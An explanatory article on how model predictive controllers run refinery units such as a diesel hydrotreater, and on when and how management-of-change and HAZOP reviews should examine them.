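# Hazard reviews of model predictive control projects in refineries and chemical plants, and what they offer for machine-learning controllers

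## How a predictive controller runs a process unit

Oil refineries and chemical plants consist of process units, such as furnaces, reactors and distillation columns, each of which performs one step in turning raw material into product. Automatic controllers hold the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in a unit near the values the operators want. Most of these controllers control one variable each. Model predictive control (MPC) is software that sits above them and coordinates many variables at once. It uses a mathematical model of the unit to predict how the process will respond, calculates the best sequence of adjustments within a set of limits, applies the first, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

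Engineers at Shell Oil first applied a controller of this kind in 1973. By 1999 vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, and 67% of those they had classified by industry were in refining (Qin and Badgwell, 2003, *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*). Advanced process control (APC) is a broader name for any control scheme above the basic single loops, but in refineries it mostly means MPC.

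A manipulated variable (MV) is a setpoint or valve position that the predictive controller may move. A controlled variable (CV) is a measured or calculated quantity that the controller keeps at a target or within limits. A disturbance variable (DV) is a measured influence, such as the temperature of the incoming feed, that the controller accounts for but cannot change.

### The layers of control

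*Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four tiers. The lowest tier consists of field devices, which are the sensors that measure the process and the valves and other actuators that change it. Above them, the plant's distributed control system (DCS) runs the individual control loops and the operators' screens. About once a second, a flow loop in the DCS compares the measured flow with its setpoint, the target value, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference.

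The predictive controller is the next layer up and runs about once a minute. It usually sends new setpoints to the DCS loops, which move the valves. In Qin and Badgwell's scheme, an optimiser for each unit runs hourly above the predictive controller, and a plant-wide optimiser runs daily above that. Skogestad (2023) writes in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that industry usually has no optimisation layer, so people make the economic choices by hand or engineers build them into the control layer.

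The layers have to work at clearly different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it. The lower figure is based on a loop that approaches its setpoint exponentially, which covers 98.2% of the distance in four time constants and so has practically finished responding to one setpoint change before the next arrives. At a ratio of three or less, the layers begin to interact and performance suffers. A sticking valve or a badly tuned DCS loop can therefore degrade the performance of a good predictive controller. *Model predictive controller design of hydrocracker reactors* (Gökçe, 2011) describes how engineers at the Turkish refiner Tüpraş first retuned loops, repaired or replaced valves and corrected transmitter errors when preparing such a controller for the company's Izmit refinery.

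A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a dangerous limit, an action called a trip. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, places ordinary control within the normal operating limits and protective trips at the safe operating limits, and recommends that the trips be sufficiently independent of the control system. HSE also expects designers to consider how an ordinary control system can fail if the failure would make the safety system act more often. This seems to apply to a predictive controller, which should not be able to disable a separate trip but can push the unit towards one with a run of bad setpoints.

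### The example: a diesel hydrotreater in Kuwait

A 2017 design specification for a diesel hydrotreater at Kuwait's Mina Abdullah refinery lists 21 controlled variables, 10 manipulated variables and 3 disturbance variables. The controller is Honeywell's Profit Controller, a commercial MPC product. Because the specification records intentions before start-up, it is good evidence of how engineers planned to limit the controller but not of how it later behaved.

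A hydrotreater removes sulphur and nitrogen from oils such as diesel. It mixes the oil with hydrogen at high pressure and passes the hot mixture over beds of solid catalyst, where the sulphur and nitrogen react to form hydrogen sulphide and ammonia. Later equipment removes these products. The reactor has to be hot enough for the diesel to meet its sulphur limit, but extra heat wears out the catalyst sooner. As the catalyst ages, the operators must raise the temperature to get the same result.

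The reactions also release heat, which makes bed temperature a safety matter. A hotter bed reacts faster, and the faster reaction heats the bed further. Cold hydrogen injected between the beds, called quench, limits the rise. Digital Refining's *Reactor runaways automatic or manual depressuring* defines a temperature excursion as an unexpected rise of 15 °F (8 °C) or more, partly because a rise of about that size doubles the reaction rate over zeolite catalysts. These catalysts are used in hydrocrackers, which break heavy molecules into lighter ones and have more violent reactions than hydrotreaters, but the article treats a 15 °F rise as significant in any unit of this family. Operating procedures can be stricter. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that operators at the refiner Tosco's hydrocrackers had to cool the inlet or add quench when any reactor temperature was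 5 °F (2.8 °C) above normal.

Mina Abdullah's unit needs extra care because its feed includes gas oil from a coker, a unit that cracks heavy residue. Coker products are rich in olefins, which give off more heat when they react with hydrogen. The American refiners' association AFPM advises that units with such feeds need more cooling in reserve, and gives the example of a hydrocracking bed whose quench fell because of a faulty temperature reading. If the reserve is too small, other protection layers have to respond. In another AFPM discussion, Blake Myrick of the catalyst company Haldor Topsoe said that an operator's response should be enough for an excursion, but that the SIS should depressure the reactor automatically in a true runaway.

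Gökçe describes, for example, a controller on the Izmit hydrocracker with seven MVs and 28 CVs. The MVs are the inlet temperatures of seven catalyst beds. The CVs are the temperature rise, average temperature and highest reactor wall temperature for each bed, six quench valve openings, and conversion, the share of the feed that leaves as product. The valve openings are included so that the controller always leaves some cooling unused for an emergency. The average temperatures are weighted by catalyst weight, so with 25% of the catalyst at 380 °C, 35% at 390 °C and 40% at 400 °C, the average is 391.5 °C.

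### One control cycle

Everything the controller does depends on its model of how far and how fast each CV moves after a change in each MV or DV. Engineers normally obtain this model by experiment. At Izmit, they spent 26 days changing one inlet temperature at a time while holding the others constant, then examined 196 possible relations between seven MVs and 28 CVs. The models are nearly always linear, meaning that twice the move has twice the effect. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, counted 4,542 applications of linear products and 93 of nonlinear ones. In a learned controller, machine learning supplies the model or the decision rule.

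The controller begins each cycle by **reading its inputs**, which are the current value of every CV, MV and DV and a status that marks each sensor as working or failed. It also checks the DCS loops beneath it. If a valve is already fully open, its MV can move in only one direction. If an operator has disconnected a loop from the controller, that MV becomes another disturbance. The set of variables under control can therefore change from minute to minute.

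Next comes **correcting the prediction**. The controller compares each measured CV with the value that the model had predicted for this moment:

$$b_k = y^{m}_k - y_k$$

Here $y^{m}_k$ is the measured value at time step $k$, $y_k$ is the model's value and $b_k$ is the gap, or bias. The controller adds the bias to all its later predictions. Suppose the model gives a bed outlet temperature of 380 °C now and 384 °C in ten minutes, and the thermometer shows 382 °C. The bias is 2 °C and the corrected forecast is 386 °C. Most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey used this correction. The method assumes that the cause of the gap will persist unchanged. It removes lasting errors but makes the controller slow to counter disturbances that enter at the inlet of the process. The correction is also the same whether the gap comes from a poor model, an unmeasured change in the feed or a drifting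 thermometer.

The third step is **choosing economic targets**, the values at which the unit should eventually settle. Refineries commonly do this with a linear program, which finds the cheapest point within a set of straight-line limits. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, write it as minimising $c^{\mathsf T}\Delta u$, where $\Delta u$ is the list of total changes in the MVs and $c$ holds the cost of a unit change in each. Every MV must stay within its limits, and so must every CV after its predicted final change, given by $G\,\Delta u$. $G$ is the table of steady-state gains, which are how much each CV eventually moves per unit change in each MV.

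Each CV that the program holds exactly at a limit uses up one MV that is still free to move. The Mina Abdullah controller has ten MVs, so it can hold at most ten of its 21 CVs at chosen values, and the others must float within their ranges. Which ones it holds can change abruptly. Siang and O'Connor point out that a single disturbance or a small shift in one limit may alter the whole control strategy at the next cycle, and that operators may switch the controller off if they get no good answer to a question such as why it is cutting feed. At the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, Honeywell's product used a quadratic program for this step. A quadratic program's targets need not sit on a limit, so they tend to jump less.

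**Calculating the moves** is the fourth step. The targets fix where the unit should end up, and the controller must now find a good way there. The standard objective is a sum of two kinds of penalty:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\sum_{i} q_i\left(\hat y_{i,k+j}-r_{i,k+j}\right)^2+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\sum_{l} s_l\left(\Delta u_{l,k+j}\right)^2$$

The controller looks for the moves that make $J$ smallest while respecting

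$$u_l^{\min}\le u_{l,k+j}\le u_l^{\max},\qquad \left|\Delta u_{l,k+j}\right|\le \Delta u_l^{\max}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the present time step and $j$ counts steps into the future.
- $P$ is the prediction horizon, the number of steps over which the controller adds up CV errors, and $M$ is the control horizon, the number of steps in which it plans moves.
- $\hat y_{i,k+j}$ is the corrected prediction for CV number $i$, and $r_{i,k+j}$ is its target.
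- $u_{l,k+j}$ is the value of MV number $l$, and $\Delta u_{l,k+j}$ is its change from one step to the next.
- $q_i$ and $s_l$ are weights that engineers choose. A larger $q_i$ makes the controller hold that CV more tightly, and a larger $s_l$ makes it move that MV more gently.
- $u_l^{\min}$ and $u_l^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of the MV, and $\Delta u_l^{\max}$ is the largest permitted move in one step.

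A case with one MV and one CV shows the trade-off. Suppose a bed outlet is 3 °C too cold, and the model predicts that the outlet will warm by 1.5 °C for each degree added at the inlet. With $q=1$ and no penalty on moves, the best move is 2 °C, which closes the gap at once. With a move penalty of $s=2.25$, the best move is 1 °C, which closes half the gap, and the next cycle closes half of what remains.

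Now suppose the model has the sign wrong, and the outlet falls by 1.5 °C for each degree. After the first move the outlet is 4.5 °C too cold, so the controller makes successively larger moves in the same direction. Nothing in $J$ stops this, and the bias correction makes it worse because it accurately reflects the growing error. The upper limit on the MV does stop it, which is why reviewers should spend so much time on limits and the clamps that enforce them outside the controller.

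MV limits are usually stricter than CV limits. Every product in the survey allowed hard limits on MVs and on their rate of change, which the calculation may never break. Most treated CV limits as soft in this step, meaning the calculation may exceed them but incurs a penalty for doing so. After a large disturbance, there may be no combination of MV values that keeps every CV in range. If the CV limits were hard, the calculation would then have no solution, or the controller could become unstable. So if a maximum bed temperature is entered as a soft CV limit, the controller tries to keep the bed below it but cannot guarantee that it will.

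Qin and Badgwell report that Honeywell's algorithm, unlike the standard formula, put no direct penalty on moves, a difference that matters for the example. It left a CV alone inside its range and, if the CV left that range, brought it back through a narrowing funnel of permitted values. Engineers set the speed of return as a fraction or multiple of the time the process would take to respond by itself. The survey's data date from 1999, and the 2017 product may differ. But a reviewer who asks for the move weights $s_l$ on such a controller may find none, and should ask about the speed of return and the limits on move size.

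In the last step, the controller **sends the setpoints** to the DCS. It sends only the first move in the series it has planned. A minute later, it reads the plant measurements again and makes a new plan.

### Why companies install these controllers

The most profitable operating point of a unit usually lies where several limits meet, such as the highest permissible furnace temperature and the highest sulphur content that a customer will accept. Operators tend to avoid such points and stay in what *Implementing Advanced Process Control for Refineries and Chemical Plants* (Howes, Le Pore and colleagues, 2014) calls a "comfort zone", where ordinary swings in the process do not break any limit. Smaller swings allow the unit to run closer to its limits. If a temperature with a limit of 400 °C varies by 6 °C either way, its average can be no higher than 394 °C. If better control cuts the variation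 to 2 °C either way, the average can rise to 398 °C. Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who developed one of the first predictive controllers, argued in the 1970s that the profit comes from this shift in the average and that steadier operation brings little by itself.

The financial gain from predictive control is harder to estimate. Richalet's group reported a gain of $150,000 a year from one distillation column. Howes and colleagues report production gains of 2 to 10%, but their article also promotes software from a company called PiControl, so the figures deserve some caution.

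Predictive control could make a unit safer or less safe. Gökçe, a Tüpraş employee, judged that the Izmit controller made operation safer because it intervened before reactor temperatures reached critical limits. That is plausible while the controller works. But if it fails or acts on a false reading, operators have less time to respond when the unit is running 2 °C from a limit than when it is running 6 °C away. Companies have two established procedures for examining such risks before they make a change.

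### HAZOP and management of change

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured meeting in which a team examines a design section by section. The team normally includes a process engineer, a control engineer and an experienced operator. For each section, they combine guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as flow and temperature to list deviations from the intended design, such as "less flow" in a quench line. They then ask what could cause each deviation (a stuck valve, or a low setpoint from the predictive controller), what would follow (a hotter catalyst bed), and which safeguards already exist (an alarm, a trip). If the safeguards look inadequate, the team recommends an action and names someone to carry it out. The team records the discussion line by line in a worksheet. A control HAZOP, or CHAZOP, applies the same method to the control system itself.

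Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which a company reviews and authorises a change to a plant before anyone makes it. The person proposing the change describes it and gives the technical reason. Specialists assess how it could affect safety, and an authorised manager approves it, rejects it or asks for more work. Before start-up, staff update the drawings and operating instructions and train the people whose work the change affects. Swapping a part for an identical one normally needs no such review, but a temporary change normally does. MOC sets out who must examine a change and who must sign for it, and a HAZOP is one method the reviewers can use.

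## When a controller project needs a hazard review

Adding a predictive controller to a running unit changes how the plant chooses its setpoints, but not its pipes, vessels or chemical reactions. The company has to decide whether that change calls for a hazard review. Law in the United States and Europe requires companies to have procedures for reviewing changes to hazardous plants, but does not specify how thorough each review should be.

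### What the law counts as a change

The main American rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), issued by OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety. It applies, among other cases, to a process with 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas, or of liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F (38 °C), in one location. The rule therefore covers much of a refinery.

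Paragraph (l) requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before making a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time period for the change and who must authorise it.

The paragraph exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new server with the same specification as the failed one would qualify, but a plant's first predictive controller would not, because it replaces no earlier controller. Software upgrades are less clear, because an engineer could argue that a new release does everything in the old specification and is therefore a replacement in kind.

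The rule itself does not mention software, but an appendix, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, includes "computer program revisions" and changes in alarms and interlocks among its examples of equipment changes. Its examples of technology changes include new operating conditions "to improve yield or quality", which is close to the purpose of predictive control. OSHA's training document *MOC System Design* also suggests that companies consider changes to controls and computerised systems. The appendix adds no legal duty, but it is good evidence of how OSHA interprets the rule. Under that interpretation, both a new controller and a new release of its software need an MOC.

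An MOC need not include a HAZOP, however. Before start-up, OSHA requires a full process hazard analysis for a new facility, but for a modified one it requires only that the change has met the terms of paragraph (l), which don't specify how to judge the effect on safety. A company could therefore comply with a short form if the form actually dealt with that effect.

The HAZOP must eventually cover the controller, because OSHA requires employers to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. If a company installs a controller one year after a revalidation and reviews it only by checklist, the controller could run for four years before a hazard analysis team looks at it.

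European law is less specific. The Seveso III directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), requires companies with major-accident hazards to adopt procedures for planning modifications to installations, processes or storage facilities. Britain's *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, Schedule 2* (2015), known as COMAH, has the same wording. Neither text mentions software or prescribes a type of study in its clause on change. The British schedule does require a safety management system proportionate to the hazards, and procedures for systematically identifying major hazards in normal and abnormal operation.

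According to HSA's *Guidance on Significant Modifications*, Ireland's version of the regulations requires an operating company to notify the regulator before making any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. A controller that stays within existing limits probably wouldn't require notification, but a project that also raised a reactor's maximum temperature might.

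*Management of Change* (2017), the European Commission Joint Research Centre's advice to inspectors, defines a change as anything, permanent or temporary, "which may have some influence on safety conditions". It exempts identical replacements and "instrument or control system changes within pre-defined parameters", such as a temperature that may fluctuate within a certain range. The second exemption is the passage most likely to cause an argument, because a project engineer could read it as covering a predictive controller whose limits match the operators' existing ones.

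That reading seems too generous. The example concerns a change in temperature, not the installation of software that makes such changes. The same document lists changes to "supporting IT programmes and control room configurations" among the typical technical changes that need an MOC. A more natural reading is that installing the controller counts as a change, but each setpoint move it later makes within its limits does not. OSHA treats human operators in much the same way. It accepts that they need flexibility to run the plant within its established parameters, and requires an MOC for their operation only when it goes outside those parameters.

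A project may need a hazard review before the controller exists. The Joint Research Centre counts plant trials to improve process performance as changes, and OSHA's appendix mentions experimentation. The 26 days of model-building tests at Izmit look like such a trial. A company that reviews only the finished controller may therefore miss an earlier change.

### What the industry's own guide adds

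RP 557, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas industry's trade association, is the obvious source of advice specific to controllers. The first edition, API's *Guide to Advanced Control Systems* (2000), describes common practice in refineries for finding, justifying, managing, implementing and maintaining advanced control applications. The second edition, API's *Guide to Advanced Control Systems* (2013), has 53 pages, up from 38, and API reaffirmed it in 2024.

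RP 557 sets no clear trigger for a hazard review. The second edition has eight chapters, including ones on advanced control projects, technology, design and application maintenance. None is titled hazard review or MOC, though the chapters on projects and design would be natural places for advice on them. The first edition's scope leaves the decision to the user. Companies experienced in advanced control may keep their own equivalent practices, and API does not ask anyone to follow the guide where it does not suit the circumstances.

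### The argument that operators could already do it

Neither the law nor API fixes the depth of the review, so a project team can argue for a light one. Its best argument is that the controller only moves setpoints that an operator could already move. The unit's HAZOP should already cover, for example, a setpoint that is too high for a reactor's inlet temperature. The catalyst bed gets hotter, an alarm sounds and, if nobody responds, the safety system trips the unit. This sequence is the same whether a person or a computer chose the setpoint, so a separate study would repeat the existing analysis and only add the predictive controller as a cause.

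The argument seems right when the controller changes one setpoint at a time. The controller may even be safer than an operator, since it can keep every move within a maximum size and does not get tired. The argument is much less convincing when the controller changes several setpoints at once. The objections that follow are mostly inferences from how predictive control works, and no accident statistics support them.

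The Mina Abdullah controller has ten MVs. A HAZOP that considers each setpoint alone, either too high or too low, has 20 cases to examine. If each MV can rise, fall or stay where it is, the number of combined movements is

$$3^{10}-1=59{,}048$$

An operator could make any of these changes, but tends to change one or two setpoints and wait for the result, while the controller may change all ten every minute.

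Limits on individual setpoints do not completely solve this, because a limit that is reasonable when other variables are near their normal values can be unsafe when another variable is also at its limit. Suppose the highest permitted inlet temperature would raise a bed's outlet temperature by 6 °C, and the lowest permitted quench flow would raise it by 5 °C. Neither alone reaches the 8 °C rise that Digital Refining's article treats as an excursion, but together they would raise the outlet temperature by 11 °C if the effects simply add.

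A controller with a good model would predict the 11 °C rise and avoid it, because bed temperature is one of its controlled variables. It should handle such combinations of moves better than a person could. The main danger is several moves based on the same error. If a faulty thermometer reads a bed's temperature as 10 °C too low, the controller may raise the inlet temperature and cut the quench in the same cycle, since both appear to bring the bed back to its target. A gain with the wrong sign could similarly cause the controller to move several MVs wrongly at once.

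This affects the existing HAZOP as well as the controller. A worksheet may list "quench control" as the safeguard against a high inlet temperature. That was reasonable when separate loops controlled the inlet temperature and the quench, and an operator chose their setpoints. Once one predictive controller sets both, a single mistake can cause the high temperature and weaken the safeguard against it. The problem is smaller if the controller sends only a temperature setpoint to a DCS loop, which then opens the quench valve based on its own measurement. It returns if the loop and the predictive controller use the same faulty thermometer. OSHA requires a hazard analysis to address a plant's controls "and their interrelationships", which a predictive controller changes.

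Another weakness is that operators under manual control mostly do not run as close to the limits as the controller does, though they were always free to, as Control Global's *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm* (2018) notes. The controller's smaller margin gives them less time to respond. If a fault heats a bed by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has 12 minutes to act when the unit is 6 °C below its limit, but only four when it is 2 °C below. A HAZOP that relied on the operator noticing in time may have been right for the 6 °C margin but wrong for the 2 °C margin.

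Moving a process closer to a limit creates no new hazard, but it may make an existing one more frequent and leave less time to respond. A conventional HAZOP could easily miss this. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* points out that a HAZOP identifies hazards but does not estimate their likelihood. Somebody therefore has to check separately whether the current alarms still give enough warning.

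The argument that a controller can only do what operators could already do is a good reason not to repeat the unit's HAZOP line by line, but not a good reason to skip the review altogether. The review can be fairly narrow, covering errors that affect several setpoints together, safeguards that now depend on the controller, and how much time operators have to respond near a limit.

### Evidence from incidents

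Accident records could show whether these concerns matter in practice. The available figures are old and cover all kinds of computer control, but they show where companies went wrong when they switched plants to it.

P. G. Jones, who worked in HSE's technology division, published two sets of incident data. The first, in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, drew on about fifty reports that HSE had gathered over a few months. About half involved software problems, a third miscommunication between operators and the computer, and another third maintenance. Only a tenth came from computer hardware faults. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some incidents must have had more than one cause.

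One of Jones's examples of a software problem is programmers not understanding the process dynamics, which resembles a predictive controller having a bad model. Another is people modifying control programs without authorisation, which an MOC is meant to prevent. Jones also complained that a "remarkable number" of companies did not adequately understand the control systems they were using. Some had what Jones called the "black-box" syndrome, believing that nothing could go wrong now that the computer was running the plant.

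The second set appeared in 1991, when Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, sorted the causes of incidents under eight headings.

| Cause | Share | What the evidence indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Poor safety integrity | over 30% | No back-up or safety devices |
| Poor maintenance | over 15% | Incorrect reassembly |
| Poor specification of the system's functions | over 10% | Unrecognised hazards |
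| Poor design and implementation | over 10% | Components with inadequate ratings |
| Poor modification control | over 10% | Sloppy management |
| Poor installation | over 5% | Workmanship and protection |
| Poor operation | over 5% | Training and understanding |
| Poor decommissioning | over 1% | Planning and checking |

Jones attributed over 60% of the causes to specification, safety integrity, design and installation, all of which a company settles before it switches a system on. The lower bounds in the table add up to only 55% for those four, so the underlying figures must have been somewhat higher. Jones thought companies would have identified many of these problems if they had followed HSE's basic steps, which begin with a hazard assessment and end with a check that the system meets its safety specification.

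This supports an early review, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Jones did not say how many incidents the 1991 table covers, and the data include only cases that came to HSE's attention. There is also no count of computer systems that ran without trouble, so the figures can't be used to calculate an accident rate or how much a review reduces it. Jones expected the detailed analysis to appear in the spring of 1991 in an HSE report called *Out of control*.

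Poor safety integrity was the largest cause, at over 30%, and Jones illustrated it with missing back-up and safety devices. It also applies unevenly to predictive control, since a hydrotreater with a separate safety instrumented system should be much less exposed to it. The causes most relevant to predictive control are unrecognised hazards and poor modification control, each at over 10%, because both can occur on a plant with excellent trips.

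Cox, Garner and colleagues (2017), in *Hazards inherent to control systems*, warn that a control system may give the best product with typical feed but behave poorly when the plant is idling or in a turnaround, the planned shutdown for major maintenance. They use case studies to argue that hazard assessment teams may need to consider such conditions. The warning is relevant to predictive controllers because engineers usually fit a linear model to data from around the normal operating point. Case studies can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

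Neither Jones's figures nor the summary by Cox and colleagues separates predictive controllers from other control systems, so they cannot show how many accidents, if any, predictive controllers have caused. The case for reviewing these controllers rests mainly on reasoning about how they can fail, with the incident data as general support.

### Choosing the kind of review

HSE gives the most useful guidance on how much review to do. It recommends that a company have a written procedure for deciding what level of HAZOP, "if any", a modification needs. The procedure should take into account the degree of hazard, the extent of the change, the worst accident that could result and any previous HAZOP of the item. Four choices are realistic for a controller project.

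An **MOC checklist** takes the least time and effort. OSHA suggests that a checklist may be enough when the effect of a change is minor and well understood, provided that an authorised person reviews it and the people affected hear about it. Every project team has to answer the same questions, such as whether the operating instructions explain the new software. But a checklist contains only questions that somebody thought of earlier, and OSHA notes that checklists work well for very stable processes and less well after extensive change. So a checklist might suit a small revision to an established controller, or a second controller of the same design on a similar unit, but it would be a poor way to review a plant's first controller.

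A **what-if session** gives a team more freedom. The members ask questions such as "What if an analyser repeats the same reading for an hour?" or "What if the operator removes half of the MVs from the controller?" and work out the results. They can follow one fault through the whole unit, which suits software that connects the whole unit. OSHA accepts the method, alone or combined with a checklist, for a full process hazard analysis. Its weakness is that it has no guide words to take the team through every possibility, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. An experienced operator and the engineer who built the model would probably find more than a larger group without either.

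The company could instead add the controller to the unit's existing HAZOP. The team would check each line of the old worksheet to see whether the controller adds a cause or weakens a safeguard. The worksheet already lists the consequences, so the work should go quickly. The results also end up in the document that the next revalidation team will read.

*Effective revalidation of risk assessments Delta HAZOP*, an IChemE paper, describes a related method for units that have changed gradually since their last study. The review concentrates on subtle or "creeping" changes and makes sure that the company has understood and addressed their risks, though according to the paper it does not remove the need for robust MOC. It seems a good model for a unit where engineers have made many revisions to a controller, each too small to justify a study. Like any addition to a HAZOP, it suits a new controller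 less well, because worksheets usually follow the plant section by section and the controller's most important failures may cross several sections at once.

A **dedicated control HAZOP** avoids that problem because it begins with the control system. The team examines the controller's inputs, model, limits and outputs, and traces how each failure would affect the plant. This is the best way to find shared errors, but it takes the most time and the widest expertise. It can also duplicate the unit's HAZOP if the team studies every process consequence again. It makes most sense for a first installation, a controller that spans several units, or a process where a wrong move could start a runaway reaction.

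These methods can be combined. In its appendix, OSHA expects companies to use different ones for different parts of a process. A team could hold a short control HAZOP on the controller and then correct the lines of the unit's HAZOP that the controller affects. That seems better than relying on one method for everything.

The Kuwaiti hydrotreater shows how HSE's criteria might work, although British rules do not apply there. The degree of hazard is high because of the extra heat from the coker feed. The extent of the change is large, at ten MVs and 21 CVs. The worst accident is a runaway in a catalyst bed. The unit's HAZOP may cover each temperature and flow separately, but a study written before the controller existed could not have examined the controller's shared errors. A checklist alone therefore looks inadequate, and a control HAZOP with corrections to the unit's worksheet looks justified.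 The same criteria might lead to a what-if session of an hour or two for a controller that adjusted two setpoints on a product blending system.

Someone other than the person proposing the controller should decide what hazard review it needs. HSE recommends that a competent person other than the chairman of the HAZOP decide what study a change needs. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* describes reviewers who are normally independent of whoever proposed the change, and more formal reviews where the risk is higher. The control engineer has to attend because nobody else knows the model as well, but also has an interest in finishing the project. A wrong decision can have serious consequences. The Joint Research Centre lists failure to identify the increased risk of a proposed change among the common types of management-of-change failure associated with chemical accidents.

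### How common the reviews are

The public regulations and guidance above strongly support putting a new predictive controller through MOC. Company practice is much harder to establish, and these documents do not show that refineries usually give a new controller a HAZOP, or even a what-if session.

Published descriptions of controller projects tend not to focus on hazard reviews. In *General Objectives and Benefits of an Advanced Process Control System*, Felorzabihi, Jones and Vazquez-Esparragoza of the contractor KBR outline an advanced control design for a new refinery of 400,000 barrels a day. They list the units that would have controllers, the general control strategy, the expected cost and the financial benefits. They say that advanced control can increase plant safety but do not mention a hazard review. This is only weak evidence that KBR planned none, because the project was at an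 early design stage and a conference summary written to explain benefits is unlikely to describe a safety procedure.

A requirement for such a review is more likely to be in a company's internal standards. HSE observes that most companies develop their own modification procedures from experience, good industry practice and the advice of their own departments. API's guide also allows users to apply their own methods. Many companies may therefore require hazard reviews of predictive controllers in rules the public never sees. Neither API's published scope nor KBR's summary identifies such a company, but two documents are too small a sample to suggest that these companies are rare.

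Even a written requirement would not prove that the reviews take place. Refineries have been legally required to manage changes since the 1990s, yet OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists MOC among the five areas in which inspectors issued the most citations during a national programme of refinery inspections. Completed worksheets and signed change forms for named controllers would be the best evidence of what companies actually do, but companies rarely publish them.

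## How to run the hazard review

In a control HAZOP, the reviewers trace information through the controller and then through the setpoints to the process, rather than tracing oil and gas through a unit's pipes as they would in an ordinary HAZOP.

### How control HAZOP grew out of process HAZOP

HAZOP began with large plants that ran steadily. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces it to 1964, when a division of the British chemical company ICI applied method study, a way of questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. ICI tried the full technique on a boiler plant in 1968. The guide words suited what engineers could see on a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments but hardly shows a computer that calculates setpoints.

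By the late 1980s safety specialists were proposing separate studies for computers. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes a scheme that Pitblado and colleagues proposed in 1989. Its three tiers are, in order, a conventional HAZOP, a study of the computer system and a study of human factors, each with its own guide words. HSE issued a research report on HAZOP for computer-controlled plants in 1991, and Kaiser, Bearrow and colleagues presented *Hazop Techniques For Computer Based Control Systems* at an American symposium on process plant safety in 1994.

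The international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, followed in 2001. BSI published the same text in Britain as *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), which gives the guide words separate meanings for programmable electronic systems. The handbook *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, whose development Crawley recounts, added a chapter on computer-controlled processes in its second edition (2008). In the third edition, the chapter *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* describes two levels of study, an "enhanced" HAZOP and a CHAZOP that examines the computer system in full.

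One of the standard's sample worksheets, for an oil vaporizer (a furnace that boils oil inside a coil), shows what a control HAZOP adds. Under "more oil flow", BSI lists a wrong setpoint as a possible cause, finds no safeguard, and suggests checking the valve and perhaps adding a low-temperature alarm. The row does not explain how the setpoint came to be wrong, which is where most of the discussion should start for a unit under predictive control.

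### The documents

A HAZOP can only consider what appears on the design documents, as BSI warns. For programmable systems the standard suggests diagrams of data flow, timing, logic and changes of state, none of which would normally show a process model. A leader who collected only those would leave out the most important part of a predictive controller. A more suitable set, inferred from how these controllers work, has seven documents:

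- The functional design specification describes what the controller should do and when it should hand control back to the operators. The team needs it to decide what counts as a deviation.
- The table of variables lists every CV, MV and DV with its instrument. It may reveal that two variables depend on one thermometer.
- The model gain matrix lets the team check the direction and size of every response that the controller expects.
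- The limit table gives the range that an operator may set for each variable, the wider range that only engineers can change, and any clamps in the DCS. Those values need a check of their own, but the team has to know where they are.
- The list of calculations contains the formulas for averages and for inferentials, which are calculated estimates of qualities that the plant measures rarely or late.
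- The unit's existing HAZOP supplies the consequences of each process deviation, and the safeguards that the controller might weaken.
- The trip and alarm settings show how far the unit can drift before something outside the controller responds.

According to BSI, the best time for a HAZOP is just before the company freezes the design. This timing is hard to apply to a predictive controller, because the specification is written well before the plant tests that produce the model's gains. A review of the Mina Abdullah specification could have covered the variables and the intended limits, but probably not the final model. Two reviews seem sensible, one of the specification and another once the engineers have fitted the model.

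The leader should also look for what the specification leaves out. Most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, according to BSI. For a hydrotreater, the control engineer may have to explain at the meeting what the controller should do with fresh catalyst, with nearly spent catalyst, or when the coker stops sending feed.

### The team

The 2001 standard recommends at least four people and rarely more than seven, because a larger team works more slowly. The NSW Department of Planning suggests five to eight. The standard's second edition, from 2016, dropped the numbers and instead calls for a team with every relevant area of knowledge, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017). Seven people would be enough for most predictive controllers.

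The leader should have no close connection with the project, and so no reason to rush awkward questions. The recorder needs enough technical knowledge to record an argument about model gains correctly. If a vendor built the controller, the vendor's engineer should attend to explain it, along with the refinery's control engineer, who will maintain it. BSI similarly says that both the contractor and the client should attend.

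The process engineer knows which way each temperature should move, so they are the most likely to notice a gain with the wrong sign. An operator from the unit knows what people on shift will do when the controller behaves strangely, which may include switching it off. The instrument engineer knows which readings share a sensor, a cable or an input card. The NSW Department of Planning points out that a single failed card can remove several channels of information and control at once.

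Other specialists can attend just the parts that concern them. An engineer responsible for the SIS should be there when the team lists safeguards, and whoever supplies the prices when it discusses economic targets. The New South Wales guidance also recommends that at least one team member have the authority to approve expensive changes.

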